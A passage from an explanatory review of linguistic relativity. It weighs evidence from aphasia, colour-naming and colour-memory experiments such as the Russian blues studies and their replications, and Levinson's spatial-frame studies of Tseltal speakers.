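The same argument would make the concept of a carburettor innate, which is a problem for it. Fodor could reply that people build this concept from simpler ones, but he doubted that most words can be defined in simpler terms. He was willing to accept that people have a very large number of innate concepts, but most of his critics were not.

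They usually reject the second step. A child might build a concept while learning the word, instead of guessing which of its existing concepts the word matches. Carey has argued that children learn number concepts this way. Young children can recite "one, two, three, four, five" before they know what most of the words mean. They learn the meanings of the first few separately, and then notice that each further word in the list stands for one more thing than the one before. On this account, a child does not need to have the concept SEVEN already, because the list of words helps to create it. This may also be why the Pirahã in Brazil, whose language has no exact number words, have trouble with tasks that require exact quantities.

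Some experiments with labels fit this account. Children can compare sizes better after someone calls a larger object "daddy" and a smaller one "baby". But Fodor could reply that the children already had the concept and the labels only drew their attention to it. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the children could not represent the relation before hearing the labels, and failing a task does not show that.

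The case for an inner code does not depend on this argument. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend a language of thought with evidence from perception, infants, animals and adults' automatic reactions. They list features such a code should have, including separate symbols that can recombine and symbols for logical operations. Carey accepts that some creatures without language have some of these features, but not that they have all of them. So babies may think in some code, as Fodor claimed, even if he was wrong that it already contains everything they will ever need.

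### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Determinism also requires that speakers of different languages differ deeply in what they can think. Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the most extreme form of this claim makes no sense.

A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a way of dividing up and organising experience. Davidson took people to have different schemes only if they speak languages that nobody can translate into one another. He asks what reason there could be to call people's sounds a language if nobody could translate them even in part. Saying that the speakers' sentences are mostly true, but in terms foreign to us, does not supply a reason. To explain what would make the sentences true, we would have to state the conditions in a language we understand, and that would be translating them.

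Partial failures of translation seem more plausible than total ones, but Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume that speakers share most of the interpreter's beliefs. If your companion calls a passing boat a "yawl" when it looks to you like a ketch, he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently. You can tell which only if you agree about boats, masts and much else. Davidson concluded that there is no clear line between having different concepts and having different beliefs.

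He also pointed out that Whorf stressed how much Hopi differs from English, yet used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

Part of Davidson's argument is open to challenge. A person might recognise a language from the way its speakers cooperate, teach and trade, well before translating any of it. And a physics textbook has meaning even if a child can't understand it. Davidson's argument is strongest against the possibility of a language that nobody could ever translate or learn.

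It also doesn't rule out smaller differences. *Goluboy* translates well enough as "light blue", but Russian speakers might be quicker to notice the difference between light and dark blue. People can share nearly all their concepts but differ in which ones they use most readily.

### Talking to oneself

Many people feel that they think in words because they hear themselves doing it. In *Thought and Language* (1934), the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave an influential account of how this begins. He held that thought and speech start separately and come together at about age two. Young children then talk aloud to themselves while they play or draw. Vygotsky found that they did this more when he made a task harder, such as by leaving out a pencil they needed. One child who wanted a blue pencil decided aloud to use a red one and wet it to make it look darker. In Vygotsky's view, this talk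 later becomes silent, and people use it to plan and direct their own behaviour.

Vygotsky accepted that children think before they talk, but claimed that speech changes how they think afterwards. His view is therefore weaker than strong linguistic determinism. Aphasia in adults does not refute it, because an adult may keep abilities that talking helped to develop.

It is less clear that every adult needs inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan reported four studies meant to establish that some people don't experience it. Lind replied in 2025 that nobody has shown that such people exist, and *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026) describes the dispute. Even if such people exist, they might use words in their thinking without hearing them.

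In 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed a more specific role for language. He thought the mind has separate systems for things such as space, colour and people, and that sentences let it combine their results. Much of the evidence came from experiments in a rectangular room with one blue wall. An experimenter hides a toy in a corner, then turns a child round until the child is disoriented. To find the toy, the child has to combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall, as in "left of the blue wall". Young children often searched the opposite corner as much as the correct one. Adults did better, except while repeating speech as they heard it.

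In a larger room, however, young children did use the blue wall. Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that aphasia casts doubt on Carruthers's proposal, among others, because patients with little language can still find their way. Language may help people combine information from different systems, but it does not seem to be necessary.

### Replies to Fedorenko and colleagues

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) is one of the most direct replies. It cites evidence that some people with aphasia do have trouble with nonverbal reasoning tasks. They can find it hard to focus on a single property of things, such as the redness that cherries and bricks share. Healthy people have similar difficulties when a second task keeps them from using words. The paper also reports that people learn a category more easily if it has a name, even when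 everything else they see is the same.

They argue that separate brain areas do not show that thinking develops independently of language. Using grammar and doing arithmetic may each become a specialised skill with practice, even if language helped people acquire both. Hearing a word can also help people see an object they would otherwise miss, even though vision is not a form of language.

Lupyan and colleagues disagree with Fedorenko and colleagues about how much language contributes to thought, especially in childhood. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Lupyan and colleagues do not claim that people think in English, and Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words can make some tasks easier.

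Both groups draw on deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, and who may spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues emphasise that people with this history can still learn mathematics, work out chains of causes and gain detailed knowledge of the world, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Lupyan and colleagues emphasise that the children struggle with tasks about space and other people's beliefs. In Nicaragua, deaf children at a newly expanded school created a sign language within two generations of pupils. According to Xie and Alanwar, adults who had learned only its early form as children do worse on false-belief tasks. Since adults with aphasia mostly pass such tasks, language may be more important for learning to reason about beliefs than for doing so later. But children with little language also miss many conversations about what people think and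 want, and it is hard to separate the effect of missing them from the effect of lacking grammar or words.

*Brain function in language and associated networks in non- or minimally verbal children* argues that autistic people who speak little or not at all are a better test than aphasia, because many of them never acquired language. People with aphasia acquired language before it was impaired, so this is a real gap in the argument from aphasia. Some of these autistic people score normally on non-verbal intelligence tests, but their understanding of meaning is below normal. But autism affects much more than language, so this evidence cannot show that the lack of language is responsible for their poorer understanding.

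Other critics question the measurements. Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue that language is spread widely across the brain, and that researchers miss much of it when they subtract one task from another and average the results. If they are right, people may be using language even when their "language areas" appear inactive. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025) raises a similar problem with the tests. In one standard intelligence test, people put pictures in order so that they tell a story. Psychologists have often grouped it with tests of perception, but people may well use language to work out the story. Both points weaken the evidence from healthy people more than the evidence from aphasia. S.O. could not tell who killed whom in a spoken sentence, so it is very unlikely that he relied on silent sentences to think.

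This evidence contradicts the general form of linguistic determinism, because people who can barely use grammar can still reason in complex ways, and people can grasp ideas that have no name. Children may still need language to develop some concepts, or may develop them much earlier with its help. The evidence also has little bearing on the weak form of linguistic relativity, because studies of aphasia compare people who have language with people who have lost it, whereas the weak form predicts differences between speakers of different languages, such as Russian and English.

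## Whether colour words change how people see and remember colours

Colour became the standard test of the weak form of linguistic relativity because researchers can measure what people are looking at. They can specify a shade by its hue, lightness and saturation (how vivid it is) and show the same shade to people in Boston and in Papua New Guinea, which they can't do with a concept like formality. Languages also have different numbers of words for the same range of shades, so researchers can compare how people with different colour vocabularies respond to the same colours.

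Researchers have asked people to remember colours, to judge which ones are most alike, to match colours they can see, and to look at colours while electrodes record their brain activity. An effect in one task need not appear in the others. For example, colour words could affect how well people remember a colour without affecting how it looks to them.

### Memory for colours

In 1954, Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg asked English-speaking students to name 24 colours. The students quickly gave the same short names for some colours but long and varied descriptions of others. A separate group then looked at a few of the colours and tried to find them again on a chart of 120. They were better at finding the colours that were easy to name, especially when they had several colours to remember and had to wait longer.

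This study compared colours rather than languages, so the result may simply reflect that some colours are more distinctive and therefore easier both to name and to remember. A better test, by Lenneberg and John Roberts, compared English speakers with speakers of Zuni, an Indigenous language of New Mexico. Zuni has one word for yellow and orange, and Zuni speakers had more trouble than English speakers remembering those colours.

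In 1969, a study by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay suggested that colour words differ much less between languages than they seem to. They showed speakers of twenty languages a chart of coloured chips and asked them to mark the range and the best examples of each basic colour word. A basic word is a simple, familiar one that applies to all kinds of things, so "blond" does not count. From these results and written reports on 78 more languages, they concluded that languages draw their basic words from eleven categories and gain them in a partly fixed order. If a language has only two basic words, they are for black and white. The third is for red, and green and yellow come next. People also chose nearly the same chips as best examples, whatever their language.

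Most of these speakers lived around San Francisco and knew English, which may have made their answers more alike. Berlin and Kay did not treat eleven basic colour terms as a firm limit, and allowed that Russian might have twelve. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) lists Italian, Turkish, Greek, Maltese, Japanese and Thai among the languages with two basic blues.

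Eleanor Heider then tested memory among the Dani, who live in the highlands of western New Guinea. Their language had two basic colour words, one roughly for dark, cool colours and one for light, warm ones. Heider showed people a colour chip for five seconds, waited thirty seconds, and asked them to find it among 160. The Dani made more mistakes than Americans overall, but both groups did best with the chips that English speakers consider the best examples of red, green, blue and so on. The Dani had no separate words for these colours, so their vocabulary could not explain the advantage. Many psychologists concluded that colour perception shapes colour words and not the other way round.

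In 1979, Richard Shweder and John Lucy, the defender of Whorf's work on Hopi, found a problem with this test. On Heider's chart, the best examples stood out from their neighbours more than other chips did, which made them easier to find again. The advantage disappeared when Lucy and Shweder used a chart that corrected for this.

In a 2000 study, Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff repeated Heider's memory test with the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, who have five basic colour words. The word *nol* covers green, blue and purple, while *wor* covers yellow, orange and brown. Berinmo therefore has no border between green and blue, but it has one between *nol* and *wor* that English lacks. The Berinmo's mistakes on the test matched their own colour words better than they matched English speakers' mistakes.

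Roberson and colleagues also used a simpler task, in which a person sees a colour briefly and soon afterwards picks it out from a pair. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* (Cibelli, Xu and colleagues, 2016), English speakers did better when one colour was green and the other blue than when both had the same name. Berinmo speakers did better when the two colours had different names in Berinmo, but not when the names differed only in English.

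This is much stronger evidence than a link between names and memory within English. The two groups differed in schooling, surroundings and much else, but it is hard to see why those differences would help each group at the colour borders in its own language. The result doesn't show how the words helped. The Berinmo might remember the colours themselves differently, or they might remember that the colour was *nol* and use the name to choose.

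### Why colour vocabularies resemble one another

Colour vocabularies resemble one another, as Berlin and Kay argued, but they also differ, as Roberson and colleagues argued. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed an explanation for both in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018). A good vocabulary balances precision against effort, because having more words lets a speaker tell a listener more precisely which colour they have in mind, but a larger vocabulary is harder to learn and use.

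Zaslavsky and colleagues measured both sides in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The complexity of a vocabulary is the amount of information a speaker's choice of word carries about the colour in the speaker's mind. If people use two words equally often and are never unsure which applies, the complexity is one bit. With eight such words it is three bits. Informativeness is the amount of information the word gives a listener about the actual colour. For a given balance between the two, the most efficient vocabulary has the lowest value of

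complexity − β × informativeness

where the number β says how much informativeness is worth. When β is low, the best vocabulary has a few broad categories, and as β rises it has more and narrower ones.

The vocabularies of more than a hundred languages lie close to this optimum, though at different values of β. Xie and Alanwar cite similar findings for names of animals and containers, for personal pronouns, and for grammatical markers of number and tense.

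So English and Berinmo can both be efficient even though they have different numbers of colour words, but this doesn't show whether the words affect their speakers. The calculation is also based on the assumption that everyone perceives colours in the same way, so its success is not evidence against a difference in perception.

### Choosing the odd one out

In 1984, Paul Kay and Willett Kempton published one of the best-known results in favour of linguistic relativity. They compared speakers of English with speakers of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico that has one word for both green and blue. They showed people three colour chips from the range between green and blue and asked which was most different from the other two.

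Suppose an English speaker would call chips A and B green and chip C blue, but the measured difference in colour is slightly smaller between B and C than between A and B. A is then the odd one out by measurement. In cases like this, English speakers nearly always chose C as the odd one out, whereas Tarahumara speakers were about evenly divided.

Kay and Kempton suspected that English speakers were settling a difficult choice by naming the chips. In a second experiment, they put the chips under a sliding cover so that English speakers could see only two at a time. The researchers showed A and B and pointed out that A was greener, then moved the cover to show B and C and pointed out that C was bluer. They then asked which difference was larger. Because B had been the bluer chip in one pair and the greener chip in the other, naming it no longer helped people choose. The preference for C disappeared,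 although the colours were the same.

In a 1994 passage that Winawer and colleagues quote at length, Steven Pinker argued that results of this kind are unsurprising. People who have to choose between three very similar chips must guess what the experimenter wants, he argued, and a shared name is as good a reason as any to put two together. In a memory test, they can store both an image of the colour and its name, which helps them remember it. Pinker accepted that words affect the answers in these tasks, but he denied that this shows anything about perception.

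### The Russian blues

Winawer and colleagues designed their experiment with this objection in mind. Their task had a right answer, so people did not have to guess what the experimenter wanted. The colours stayed on the screen until people responded, so memory hardly mattered. The researchers measured reaction times, which people are unlikely to adjust on purpose from one trial to the next. Some of the same researchers had already used this approach in *Effects of language on color discriminability* (Witthoft, Winawer and colleagues, 2003) and found that colour words can influence judgements even when all the colours are in view.

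The researchers recruited 26 native Russian speakers and 24 native English speakers around Boston. They excluded people who lost too many trials to mistakes or slow answers, which left 21 in each group. On each trial, a person saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which lower square was identical to the upper one. The wrong square was either two steps away on a scale of twenty blues, which made the choice hard, or four steps away, which made it easier. At the end, each person sorted the blues into two groups so that the researchers could locate that person's border between them.

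Everyone did the matching task in three conditions:

- with no second task;
- while silently repeating an eight-digit number, which is the verbal interference;
- while keeping in mind a grid of sixteen squares, four of them black.

When other people did the number and grid tasks alone, they found them equally difficult. The average times for the harder pairs, in milliseconds, were as follows:

| Second task | Russian speakers, across the border | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the border | English speakers, same side |
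|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when one square was *siniy* and the other *goluboy* than when both had the same name. Remembering the grid made little difference to this advantage, but rehearsing the digits removed it. English speakers had no clear advantage at the border between light and dark blue in any condition. Russian speakers also had no advantage on the easier pairs, averaging 998 and 999 milliseconds when there was no second task.

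If Russian speakers lose their advantage while repeating a number, language was probably contributing during the task itself. Years of choosing between *siniy* and *goluboy* might instead have permanently sharpened their vision around the border, much as learning two labels changed the network in the simulation by Tomasello and colleagues. In that case the advantage should remain, because repeating a number for a minute does not undo years of practice.

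The grid condition is necessary because any second task might distract people enough to hide a small effect. The advantage remained in the grid condition, so general distraction is a poor explanation. The result also doesn't show that people deliberately named the squares. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* explains that verbal interference can remove an influence of words even when that influence arises spontaneously.

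Russian speakers might have answered faster across the border because they were less careful. On the harder pairs with no second task, they were right in 87% of trials across the border and 93% on the same side. Winawer and colleagues ran two further analyses and concluded that this lower accuracy could not account for their findings. The evidence that the digit task affected the two groups differently was fairly weak for such an influential study (p = 0.036). If the task affected both groups equally, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 28.

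### Attempts to repeat the result

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes repeated the matching task without a second task. In Aberdeen, they tested 17 Russian speakers and 18 other people, most of them native English speakers. They used 15 of the original 20 blues and gave each person 40 trials with every pair of colours, compared with four in the study by Winawer and colleagues. Russian speakers were no faster when the colours were on opposite sides of the border. A second experiment with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow also found no advantage.

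Martinovic and colleagues suggest that dark colours produced the original result. On a light background, two dark shades can be much harder to tell apart than two lighter shades that differ by the same amount. For example, luminances of 6 and 10 are barely distinguishable against a background of 43, while 38 and 42 are easy to distinguish. Dark pairs could therefore have raised the average response time for trials with colours from the same side of the border. Slow responders tend to show larger differences between conditions, and the Russian speakers in the original study were on average 147 milliseconds slower than the English speakers.

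This could explain the advantage when people had no second task, but not why repeating digits removed it. If the advantage came only from the dark pairs, it should have remained, because those pairs were just as dark while people repeated digits and the Russian speakers were not responding any faster. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat the digit condition.

Their experiments also differed from the original in ways that may matter. The Russian speakers in Aberdeen had nearly all learned Estonian, Latvian or Lithuanian as young children, and the colours in Moscow were only half as bright. The Moscow experiment also tested colours from *goluboy* to green. The abstract reports an advantage at that border, but the main analysis found no reliable one after allowing for differences between individual pairs of colours. If the task could not clearly detect an effect between blue and green, the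 lack of one between two blues is less informative.

As the shades became lighter, the Russian speakers in Aberdeen did switch from *siniy* to *goluboy* more abruptly than the others switched from "dark blue" to "light blue". But in Moscow, showing people more of the dark shades or more of the light ones changed where they drew the border between *siniy* and *goluboy*, whereas the border between *goluboy* and green stayed where it was. So Russian speakers don't seem to have a fixed line between the two words for blue, even though they must choose between them.

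Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner found in 2015 that inexperienced people, who took 750 to 850 milliseconds to respond, were faster when the colours came from different categories, but trained people, who took 500 to 600 milliseconds, were not consistently faster. Witzel and Gegenfurtner think attention to the categories produces the advantage, and that fast, practised responses leave little time for it. This might explain some of the conflicting results, though the Russian speakers in Aberdeen showed no advantage despite responding almost as slowly as the inexperienced people, at 734 milliseconds on average.

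### The right half of the visual field

What a person sees to the right of where they are looking goes first to the left half of the brain, which handles most language in most people. Aubrey Gilbert, Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Richard Ivry reasoned that colour words should therefore have more effect on what people see on the right. In 2006, they showed English speakers a ring of coloured squares, all the same except one, and asked whether the odd square was on the left or the right. People found a green square faster among blue squares than among squares of a slightly different green, but only when the odd square was on the right. This advantage disappeared when people had to do a verbal task at the same time.

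The result fitted the theory, and the following year the same four researchers and three others reported a similar one. Several groups then failed to reproduce it, including Brown, Lindsey and Guckes in 2011, Webster and Kay in 2012, and Suegami and colleagues in 2014. In the largest attempt, Witzel and Gegenfurtner ran ten experiments with 230 observers and did not find the difference between left and right.

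Witzel and Gegenfurtner also questioned the colours used in many earlier studies. Researchers had chosen shades at equal steps on a standard colour scale, but equal steps are not always equally easy to see. If the step from green to blue looks larger than a step within green, people will tell green from blue faster than they tell two greens apart, whatever words they use. This problem affects many studies that tested speakers of only one language. It cannot explain a difference between left and right, since the same colours appeared on both sides. After so many failed replications, though, the difference that Gilbert and colleagues found was probably due to chance.

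### Brain responses to a change of colour

Greek has two basic words for blue, *ghalazio* for lighter shades and *ble* for darker ones. In *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009) compared Greek and English speakers using a task that never mentioned colour. People watched a stream of coloured shapes and responded to squares but not circles. Most circles in a block were one colour, such as light blue, but occasionally one was dark blue.

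About a fifth of a second after a rare stimulus, the electrical signal at the back of the head is often slightly more negative than after a common one. Researchers call this difference the visual mismatch negativity, and they measure it by subtracting the average response to the common stimulus from the average response to the rare one. They treat it as a sign that the brain has detected a change automatically, before the person pays attention to it. The difference was about the same size for blues and greens in English speakers, but larger for blues in Greek speakers.

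If this is right, colour words influence an early stage of vision, even when nobody is trying to compare colours. Both groups saw the same colours, so the colours cannot explain why the groups differed. But according to *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* (2017), Clifford and colleagues argued that the English speakers appeared to have paid more attention. That paper counted only three studies of brain responses whose results could not be due to poorly matched colours, and those studies had conflicting findings.

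In June 2026, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues published *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, a close replication with 27 Russian speakers that used the same colours and nearly the same procedure. The response was no larger for blues than for greens. They report a Bayes factor of 0.30, which means their data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

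What did matter was lightness. A light circle after several dark ones produced a clear negative response, whether it was blue or green, but a dark circle after several light ones did not. Martinovic and colleagues attribute this to adaptation. Brain cells respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, so a circle with a different contrast can produce a larger response just because it activates cells that have not adapted. They tested this idea in two more experiments:

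- They showed 36 English speakers light and dark versions of several colours. English has separate basic words for pink and red, and for yellow and brown, but not for light and dark blue or green. If names mattered, the warm colours should have produced a larger response, but they did not.
- They showed 25 people reds and greens, which have different names for everyone. A change from red to green produced no reliable response by itself. A change in luminance contrast did.

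The experiment with warm colours was a weaker test than it sounds, because many people did not use the expected names. As many people called the brown sample green as brown (11 each), and more people called the red sample pink than red. The experiment with reds and greens is more convincing. If this brain response does not reliably register the difference between red and green, it is unlikely to be a good measure of the difference between *ghalazio* and *ble*.

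Adaptation does not explain why Greek and English speakers differed in 2009. Martinovic and colleagues point out that the original estimate was very imprecise, since the effect could have accounted for anything from 0.4% to 27% of the relevant variation. The difference may therefore have been due to chance. Their experiment with Russian speakers had no English comparison group, so testing Greek and English speakers again would still be useful.

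Maier and Abdel Rahman (2018), in *Native language promotes access to visual consciousness*, found a different kind of effect. People watched thirteen shapes flash by, each for 41 milliseconds, and had to spot a grey semicircle and then a coloured triangle. People often miss a target that closely follows another. Greek speakers spotted 81% of the triangles that came seven shapes after the semicircle, but 62% of those that came three shapes after.

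The triangle was either light on a dark circle or dark on a light one. Greek speakers spotted triangles more often when the two shades were blue than when they were green. The 46 Russian speakers showed the same difference, but German speakers, who have one basic word for blue, did not. The study has both a comparison group and a replication with a second language, which the study by Thierry and colleagues lacked.

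The study suggests that colour words can affect whether people notice something. But people answered only after the last shape, so having two names for the blues might also have helped them remember the triangle. Early brain responses predicted who would spot the blue triangles, which favours an effect on noticing, although the doubts about such responses apply here too.

### Two ways a word could have an effect

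In 2012, Gary Lupyan proposed that words influence perception through what he calls label feedback. When a Russian speaker sees a light blue, the colour activates the word *goluboy*, which activates what the speaker knows about typical *goluboy* colours. This knowledge biases how the speaker continues to process the colour, so that it is represented as a little more like other *goluboy* shades and less like *siniy* ones. The bias lasts only while the word is active. Label feedback explains why repeating digits could remove the Russian speakers' advantage, and it predicts that hearing a colour word should strengthen the effect.

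In *Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects*, Forder, Taylor and colleagues (2016) tested whether hearing a colour word affects how well people detect colour. People heard a colour word, and then a coloured patch was shown to one eye while the other eye saw rapidly changing patterns, which can keep people from noticing the patch. They were worse at detecting the patch when the word did not match its colour. This fits label feedback, but a word also tells people what to expect, and any misleading hint might have the same effect.

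Cibelli and colleagues offer a different account, in which words affect how people reconstruct a colour that they are unsure about. Memory retains a noisy trace of the colour, and the person also remembers its category. The best guess combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

estimate = (category variance × trace + memory variance × category mean) / (category variance + memory variance)

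The variances measure spread. A large memory variance means the trace is unreliable, and a large category variance means the word covers a wide range of colours.

Suppose the true hue is 50 on some scale, and the trace is at 50 as well. The person remembers the colour as belonging to a category with a mean of 60 and a variance of 12. If the memory variance is 4, the estimate is (12 × 50 + 4 × 60) / 16 = 52.5. If the memory variance is 12, the estimate is (12 × 50 + 12 × 60) / 24 = 55. The less reliable the memory is, the further the estimate moves towards the typical colour:

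| Memory variance | Estimated hue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 52.5 |
| 12 | 55 |
| 36 | 57.5 |

The same formula can explain why people remember differences across a border better. Take two hues, 50 and 54, with a memory variance of 4. If a language puts both in the category centred on 60, its speakers will remember them as 52.5 and 55.5, so the difference shrinks from 4 to 3. Suppose another language keeps 54 in that category but puts 50 in one centred on 44, and the two categories have the same variance. Its speakers will remember the hues as 48.5 and 55.5, a difference of 7, even though both groups saw the same colours and have equally good memories.

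Adjusting a remembered colour towards the typical one for its name makes sense when the memory is poor, because most colours with that name are fairly close to the typical one. This can happen even if the two groups perceive colour in the same way.

The account predicts that words should matter more when people are less certain about the colour, and much of the evidence fits. Brown and Lenneberg found a stronger link between names and memory when people had to remember more colours and wait longer. Cibelli and colleagues found that when English speakers reproduced colours, their answers shifted towards the typical colour of each category, more clearly when they had to rely on memory. In the original Russian experiment, the advantage appeared only with pairs that were hard to tell apart, although those colours were in full view.

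Uncertainty might also explain why some replications fail, since practised participants looking at well-controlled colours have little need to rely on colour categories. But researchers could use this explanation to dismiss any failed replication unless they measure the uncertainty and predict the size of the effect beforehand. Without that, a failed replication is still evidence against the original finding.

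### Seeing, deciding or remembering

The most direct test of whether words change what people can see is to make two colours more alike until people cannot tell them apart. If colour words sharpened vision, people should detect smaller differences near the borders between the colours they name. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes review several such studies, with mostly negative results. Witzel and Gegenfurtner found that people were no better at telling colours apart at the borders between colour categories. Danilova and Mollon found the same at the border between bluish and yellowish greens.

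Korean has separate words for green (*chorok*) and blue-green (*cheongnok*). Roberson, Hanley and Pak reported in 2009 that Korean speakers were no better at detecting tiny differences at the border between these colours, but did have an advantage across it when the difference was easy to see. According to *Language and Color Perception*, English speakers had no such advantage, although they could detect differences just as small. So the Korean words did not help people see a difference, but they may have helped people respond to one they could already see.

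Colour words are more likely to affect people's decisions about colours than their basic colour vision. When two similar shades have different names, people have another reason to answer "different", and they may answer sooner. The best-known evidence for this comes from Russian speakers' judgements of blues, but failed replications make it uncertain how often it happens. Colour words may also affect what people notice in a rapid stream of images, though the evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments.

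The evidence is strongest for memory. English and Berinmo speakers are each better at telling colours apart from memory when their own language gives those colours different names, and Winawer and colleagues cite several studies in which verbal interference disrupted such effects. They also cite evidence that these differences appear in children at about the time they learn the colour words. An effect on memory is easier to explain than one on vision, as Pinker said, but it is still an effect of the language a person speaks.

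None of this supports linguistic determinism. English speakers chose the right square in 96.5% of trials in the original experiment, even though they would call all the squares "blue".

Future experiments could better separate seeing colours from making decisions about them by keeping the colours the same and changing only the task. Martinovic and colleagues (2026) recommend recording brain activity while people compare two shades in view, and again while they compare a shade with one they remember or with their idea of a named colour. If colour categories affect brain activity only when people have to use a memory or a name, the influence comes from the task and not from automatic colour vision.

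## Space, number, time and grammatical gender

Colour may be a poor place to look for effects of language, because learning of any kind is least likely to change abilities as basic as telling two hues apart. Li and Gleitman (2002), who are sceptical about linguistic relativity, accept this argument in *Turning the tables*. Researchers have also studied how people remember where things are, keep track of quantities, judge time, and think about objects whose names have a grammatical gender.

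### Left of the chair or north of the chair

The linguist Stephen Levinson distinguishes three frames of reference for describing where something is. A relative description depends on the viewer. If an English speaker says that a ball is to the left of a chair, someone on the opposite side will say it is to the right. An absolute description, such as "north of the chair", depends on fixed directions and is true for both viewers. An intrinsic description, such as "at the chair's front", depends on the parts of the chair. It is also true for both viewers, but it stops being true if someone turns the chair.

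English has words for all three ways of describing location, but English speakers rarely describe a spoon as northeast of a teacup. Speakers of Tseltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, do use directions like this for small objects. In the district of Tenejapa, the land slopes down from south to north, and people call the more southerly of two objects "uphill" of the other, even on a flat table. They have words for the left and right hand but don't use them for places outside the body. One night in an unfamiliar city, a Tenejapan at a sink asked another whether the hot tap was the uphill or the downhill one.

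In *Semantic Typology and Spatial Conceptualization* (1998), Pederson, Danziger and colleagues tested whether people who talk this way also remember this way. They first had pairs of people describe photographs to each other across a screen, to find out which frame of reference each community used for small objects. Then they ran a memory task with no direction words in the instructions. Each person looked at three toy animals in a row, all facing the same way, waited thirty seconds, turned round, walked to a second table and rebuilt the row.

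Suppose the animals faced left, which was also north. After the turn, north is on the person's right. Someone who remembered "left" will make the animals face left, towards the south, while someone who remembered "north" will make them face right. The researchers counted both answers as correct.

Speakers of Dutch and Japanese, who use "left" and "right" for objects on a table, gave an average of 0.50 absolute answers in five trials. Speakers of Tseltal, Arrernte (in Australia) and Longgu (in the Solomon Islands), who use fixed directions, averaged 4.02. The averages exclude ten people who made the animals face the same way on every trial, for example towards a window. Eight of the ten spoke Arrernte or Longgu, a quarter of the people tested in those languages.

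The difference is still very large, and people don't seem to have talked themselves through the task. Most of the Arrernte speakers had a method for remembering the order of the animals, which the task appeared to be about. Only seven of the sixteen had a method for remembering the animals' direction, and only two of those mentioned using words.

Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) argue in *Returning the tables* that language is probably the cause. A person who remembers only that a cup was to the left of a saucer cannot work out later that it was to the north, so anyone who might describe the scene in Tseltal has to note the fixed direction at the time. This is a good reason to expect Tseltal speakers to store fixed directions, but a weaker one to expect them to ignore left and right, which they could store as well.

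### Blinds, ducks and a second table

Li and Gleitman suspected that the surroundings explained the difference. The Tenejapans had done the task outdoors near a large house, and the Dutch in a laboratory. They gave a version of the task to English-speaking students at the University of Pennsylvania and changed only the setting. In a bare room with the blinds down, most of the ten students gave relative answers. With the blinds up and the library in view, or outdoors among tall buildings, about half gave absolute answers.

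In another version, they put a toy (two kissing ducks on a paper pond) at one end of each table. Students answered as the Dutch had when the ducks were on their right at both tables, and as the Tenejapans had when the ducks were at the south end of both. If a change of setting can move English speakers from one pattern to the other, the difference between communities might come from where people live. People surrounded by familiar landmarks might think in terms of them, and this might shape how they speak.

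Levinson and colleagues replied that Li and Gleitman were wrong about how the settings differed, because the Arrernte speakers had done the task in a windowless room. They also tested 20 Dutch students outdoors, between a tower block, a library and a canteen. The students gave an average of 0.60 absolute answers out of five, compared with 0.55 for Dutch people tested indoors.

Levinson and his colleagues think the American version was too easy. In the standard task, people have to pick the right three animals from a set of four, which keeps their minds off direction. Li and Gleitman handed back only the three animals they had shown. About 70% of the students who could see landmarks asked which of the two solutions to give, so many of them had noticed what the experiment was about. The same criticism applies to some of Levinson's own evidence, because the first Tseltal group also did the three-animal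 version. But Tseltal speakers later gave absolute answers in harder tasks.

A simpler explanation of the duck result is that students could have remembered the animals as facing the ducks. English speakers use this kind of intrinsic description all the time. To separate "facing the ducks" from "facing north", Levinson and colleagues put the second table at a right angle to the first, so that the animals would have to point towards the person or away from them to keep their compass direction. Dutch students followed the ducks in 3.7 of five trials on average, almost the same as the 3.8 when they turned all the way round. When other students had to choose from four animals, the average fell to 1.0, and they used left and right instead.

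The experiments had only ten students in each group, but they make it unlikely that the ducks led English speakers to think as Tseltal speakers do. The results from the American students tested outdoors are harder to explain away. These students differed from the Dutch students in nationality, and they were tested with a different number of animals and a different length of delay, so the two experiments cannot show which of these differences mattered.

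### What Tseltal speakers can do

When a task has two correct answers, people's choices show what they prefer, not what they are capable of. In *Spatial Reasoning Skills in Tenejapan Mayans*, Li, Abarbanell and Papafragou (2005) gave Tseltal speakers tasks with only one correct answer. In one task, participants memorised a card with two dots, carried it under a cover to a second table, and picked the matching card from four. Some turned the card with them as they turned, so that its left side stayed on their left, while others kept it fixed relative to the room. Those who turned the card were right 84.6% of the time and those who kept it fixed 74.0%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

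In a harder task, participants watched a ball move through a maze and then had to retrace its path. Those who could rely on their own left and right did clearly better, and their advantage was larger on longer paths. In 2011 the same three researchers and Gleitman published a longer series of experiments that supported the same conclusion. Tseltal speakers can therefore reason about their own left and right, even though they don't talk about the left side of a table. This is strong evidence against linguistic determinism.

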